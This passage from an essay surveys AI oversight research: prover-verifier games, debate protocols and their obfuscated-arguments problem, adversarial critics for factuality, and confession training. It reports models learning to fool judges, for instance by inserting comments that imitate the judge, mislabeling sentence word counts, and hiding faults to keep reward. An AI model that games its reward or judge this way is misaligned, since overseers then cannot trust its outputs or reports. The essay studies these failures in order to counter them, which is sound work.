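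Their alternative was a game between two models. A small verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers. A larger model, the prover, tries to convince the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and with incorrect ones in its sneaky role. In each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions from the earlier rounds, including incorrect ones written to fool earlier verifiers, and then train the prover against it.

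The verifier scores how convincing each solution is, and any solution that scores below the average for attempts at the same problem gets a reward of −1. Above the average, a helpful solution gets its score as a reward if it is correct and the negative of its score if it is wrong. For the sneaky role, these two rewards are swapped.

Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. But *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover's solutions were correct only about 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the model trained on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

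Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy that comes with training a model to be easy to check by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check, and loses reward if it changes the answer. A sneaky translator is told the right answer and has to argue for a different one. With small models, the solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%, while their version of the 2024 method got 22.3%. Part of that gap may be because the older method's prover had no room to reason before writing its proof.

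The translator also preserves the solver's wrong answers, which were 43% of the total, so the benefit depends on whether readers can reject them more easily after translation. Kim and Lee didn't test this with people. They only observed that the translations generally became shorter and better structured.

Both versions need known answers, to train the verifier and to decide who played their role well. Developers could build a similar game for dated events or other facts on record, and hope that the habit of writing checkable arguments carries over to harder factual questions. The sneaky role has no meaning for a claim like "Strassen's 1969 paper is the most important study of matrix multiplication" until somebody chooses a standard of importance, because without one there is no wrong answer to argue for.

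### How a debate narrows the question

Debate trains agents without an answer key. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two agents to argue against each other in short statements. A person then judges which agent gave the most true and useful information. Because only one agent can win, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a large change to a computer program. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input, and the code's author defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic then disputes one step, which relies on a software library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that it describes a different version from the one in use. The judge can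 settle this by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

Each exchange in a debate narrows the dispute to a small part of the argument. If an argument has 1,000 steps and each exchange leaves a tenth of them in dispute, three exchanges reduce it to one step. A certificate, by contrast, has to be short enough for the checker to read in full. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) recounts Irving and colleagues' proof that, with perfect play, debate lets a judge limited to polynomial time settle any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including everything in NP.

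A debater who plays perfectly can find the error in any argument they know is wrong. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debates between people in 2020 and found the obfuscated-arguments problem: a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knew the argument was wrong.

The opponent of a 1,000-step argument may know that the conclusion is false but find every step equally plausible. If they dispute a step at random, they will find the error once in 1,000 debates on average. The judge can't side with an opponent just for insisting that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument.

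### Putting probabilities on the parts

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing what the opponent has to do. In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Bob no longer has to find a flaw in Alice's argument. If she has hidden one so well that neither of them can locate it, Bob can give her subclaims low probabilities, and she can't show which of those probabilities is unreasonable.

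They prove that Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average without using much more computation than she does. (They have corrected an error in an earlier version of the main theorem.) But an honest Alice is sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion.

A chain of 100 independent subclaims that must all be true is unstable. If Bob lowers his probability for each from 100% to 99%, the probability of the conclusion falls from 100% to 37%. An argument that needs any three of five independent pieces of evidence is much more stable. Lowering the probability of each piece from 90% to 85% lowers that of the conclusion only from 99% to 97%. A historian with several independent records could therefore do well under these rules, while a correct argument that depends on a long series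 of inferences might lose. In the report's terms, the protocol allows more rejected truths in order to reduce accepted errors.

The guarantee also depends on defining human judgment on the simplest questions as correct. If people consistently misjudge those questions, their mistake will carry through to the debate's conclusion.

Guan and Hou tried to train models with this protocol on reading-comprehension questions. The models learned strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a basic mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a one-billion-parameter model that sometimes failed to state a valid probability before training.

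### Training with an opponent

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained debaters to defend assigned answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) tested a version closer to ordinary training, in which the model produces its own answer. One Gemini model plays both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticizes her solution. A weaker Gemini model, which training never updates, judges whether Alice's final answer is correct. It gives eight verdicts, and if six favor Alice, she earns a reward of 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25.

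Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that imitated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of Alice's solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. Alice's reward kept rising while accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts tracked correctness for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when training used the known answers. The two-point difference between training with and without Bob is small and comes from only a few runs. Staying near the peak matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

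Critique length and Bob's reward also affected the results. When Kenton and colleagues didn't limit the length of the critiques, Bob won nearly every debate by writing long ones, which the judge favored. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though they also leave little room to explain a subtle error. A prompt instructing Bob to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect. By late in training he rarely conceded, because his reward came from Alice's losses.

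They also tried to make the solution easier to check without adding an opponent, by asking Alice to write short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary training and then fell faster. Evidently, a format that looks easy to check can still mislead the judge.

When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, Alice's ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than her ability to solve them, which bears on whether truthfulness would also carry over. They suggest that one trick may work on every problem, while mathematical skill is more specific to each.

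All of this work was in mathematics, where a judge can sometimes work out the answer alone. Kenton and colleagues say that judges may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasion when there is no objective answer to check the verdict against, and they leave that question open. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, say that the eventual target is "fuzzy" goals, such as code that is maintainable and also passes its tests.

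### When a critic helps the judge

Much of a debate's benefit may come from a single criticism. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied debates on programming and logic problems without training the debaters. They compared a judge that heard only from the model that wrote the answer with one that also heard from a critic, which was free to agree. Adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five debater-judge pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

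In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. In training, a policy would then have fewer accepted errors to exploit.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, the judge often took the critic's disagreement as evidence, summarized it, and did less checking of its own. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the successful ones also involved the most capable models. But a developer can test both conditions before training. For open-ended writing, that test would need a sample of answers whose correctness is already known.

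*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studies claims closer to the factual ones found in reports and essays. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One pair concerns whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only funded exploratory research. Participants chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken view of the general topic.

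Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%, when people heard from a single adviser, who argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Groups of people who cast weighted votes after a debate improved from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

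The improvement for individual people is substantial, but a judge who is right 57.6% of the time would give a very noisy reward. If the judge were equally accurate on true and false statements, Youden's index would be 0.15, so a correct answer would earn only 0.15 more on average than a wrong one. The debaters also hadn't been trained to exploit these judges' mistakes.

### Testing only the weakest claim

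A critic can also choose which claim an outside checker tests, instead of trying to persuade a judge. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, in which a generator writes a biography and the critic names a fact that is likely to be wrong. FActScore then checks that fact against Wikipedia. If the fact fails, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0, and if it passes, the rewards are reversed.

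The idea follows from an identity. Let $R(s,a,c)$ be 1 if answer *a* to prompt *s* meets requirement *c*, and 0 otherwise. An answer that must meet every requirement in a set *C* is correct exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail:

$$\prod_{c \in C} R(s,a,c) = \min_{c \in C} R(s,a,c)$$

A perfect critic would always pick a requirement that the answer fails, if there is one, so checking that one requirement would be as good as checking them all. Suppose a biography has 30 claims and three are false. Checking a random claim finds an error 10% of the time, compared with 80% for a critic that picks a false claim four times in five.

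Wu and colleagues compared the method with FactTune, which checks every claim, and with ArmoRM, a reward model that scores answers without outside checks. The table shows their results for eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FActScore | Checks used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | |
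| FactTune | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC used less than a fifth as many checks as FactTune and produced slightly fewer incorrect facts, but also slightly fewer correct ones. The gains didn't come from shorter answers with fewer correct facts, as they did with some other factuality rewards. But the test covered only 50 people, and FActScore was used for both the reward and the evaluation.

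"Correct" here means that Wikipedia supports the fact. A critic trained this way would earn a reward for pointing to Ilona Varga's ten years of teaching, because only a school's archive records them. It could learn to look for true facts that Wikipedia omits as well as false claims, and the generator would learn to leave both out. The method also doesn't work for claims that no outside checker can settle, such as the one about the importance of Strassen's paper.

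### How much a passed check proves

When a critic finds nothing wrong with a claim, the passed checks can be counted as evidence for it if each has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model answers. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) show this in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* for a person who questions a model about one claim and accepts it after enough checks have passed.

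Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a check of this kind for matrix multiplication. Suppose a model outputs *C* as the product of two large matrices *A* and *B*. The checker picks a random column vector *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes far less work than multiplying the matrices. If *C* is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. Five independent checks therefore miss a wrong product at most one time in 32.

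Checking a few randomly chosen claims in a biography is a weak way to find a single falsehood. If the biography makes 30 claims and one is false, the checker has to examine 29 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. A trained critic may find it sooner, but nobody knows how likely the critic is to spot a kind of falsehood it hasn't encountered, so we can't tell how much it means when the critic finds nothing. Asking the model to explain itself may help a reader choose what to check, but in Zhang and colleagues' framework a clear explanation isn't itself evidence.

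A true claim is also more likely to fail at least one check when there are more of them, just as a long answer is more likely to fail when every claim in it has to pass. The framework covers only statements with a definite truth value.

### What a quotation can settle

A citation is a limited certificate for a claim. A program can confirm that a page exists and contains the quoted words almost as reliably as it can check a sum. A person or a model judge then has to decide whether those words support the claim. Neither check shows that the page is correct, so a model that calls Volker Strassen "Wolfgang" can pass both by quoting a real article that makes the same mistake.

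Some debate experiments avoid this problem because they use fiction. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes debates about short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hasn't read, in which debaters can use quotations that software certifies as genuine. These quotations are strong evidence because the text of a story settles what happened in it, whereas a newspaper article doesn't settle what happened in the world.

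Genuine quotations can still mislead if they are selective. Zhang and colleagues note that in an earlier study of this kind, when people judged a single adviser, many of their errors occurred because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. Combining citations with debate helps because an opponent can quote what a selective quotation left out. But if both sides can quote only from sources that repeat the same mistake, as many sources did with the toaster hoax, their quotations won't expose it.

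A reward for citations would also favor claims that somebody has already written down. It works well for dates, published results and statements by named people, but less well for a conclusion drawn from several sources, because each quotation may be accurate and the inference still wrong.

### Rewarding a model for admitting faults

A model sometimes has information about its own conduct that an outside checker lacks. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties or difficult judgments. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer.

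Rewarding the answer and the confession separately removes the usual reason to hide a fault. If a trick earned the model a reward of 1 for its answer, and admitting the trick lowered that reward to 0, the model would do best to say nothing. With separate rewards, the model keeps the 1 and earns more for admitting the trick. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" although the counts were wrong, then admitted in the confession that it hadn't met the requirement.

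Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. This figure appears to be a share of all answers, so if half of them broke an instruction, the model would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations.

OpenAI also trained a model with a weak judge that was easy to fool, using it to reward both answers and confessions. The weak judge's scores for the answers rose while a stronger evaluator's scores fell, as happened with other weak judges. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end of training they reported nearly all of the model's violations. OpenAI's explanation is that an honest account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a convincing false one. This is an encouraging sign that a confession judge can be weaker than an answer judge, though OpenAI calls the work a proof of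 concept and used relatively little computation. The judge must still score true accounts higher on the whole, because rewarding confident reports of full compliance would train the model to write those instead.

Most of the missed confessions happened because the model hadn't recognized its mistake, not because it was hiding one. Confessions are therefore more relevant to honesty than to truthfulness. A model might admit that it invented Varga's birth year, even if no source could have exposed the invention, but it would have no reason to confess an error it had learned as fact, such as that Strassen's first name was Wolfgang.

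For evaluative claims, a confession could at least disclose the standard the model used. A model that calls Strassen's paper the most important could report that it ranked the papers by influence and gave little weight to whether they settled the question. A reader who cares more about settling the question than about influence would then know to discount the verdict, although the confession would not show which weighting was right.
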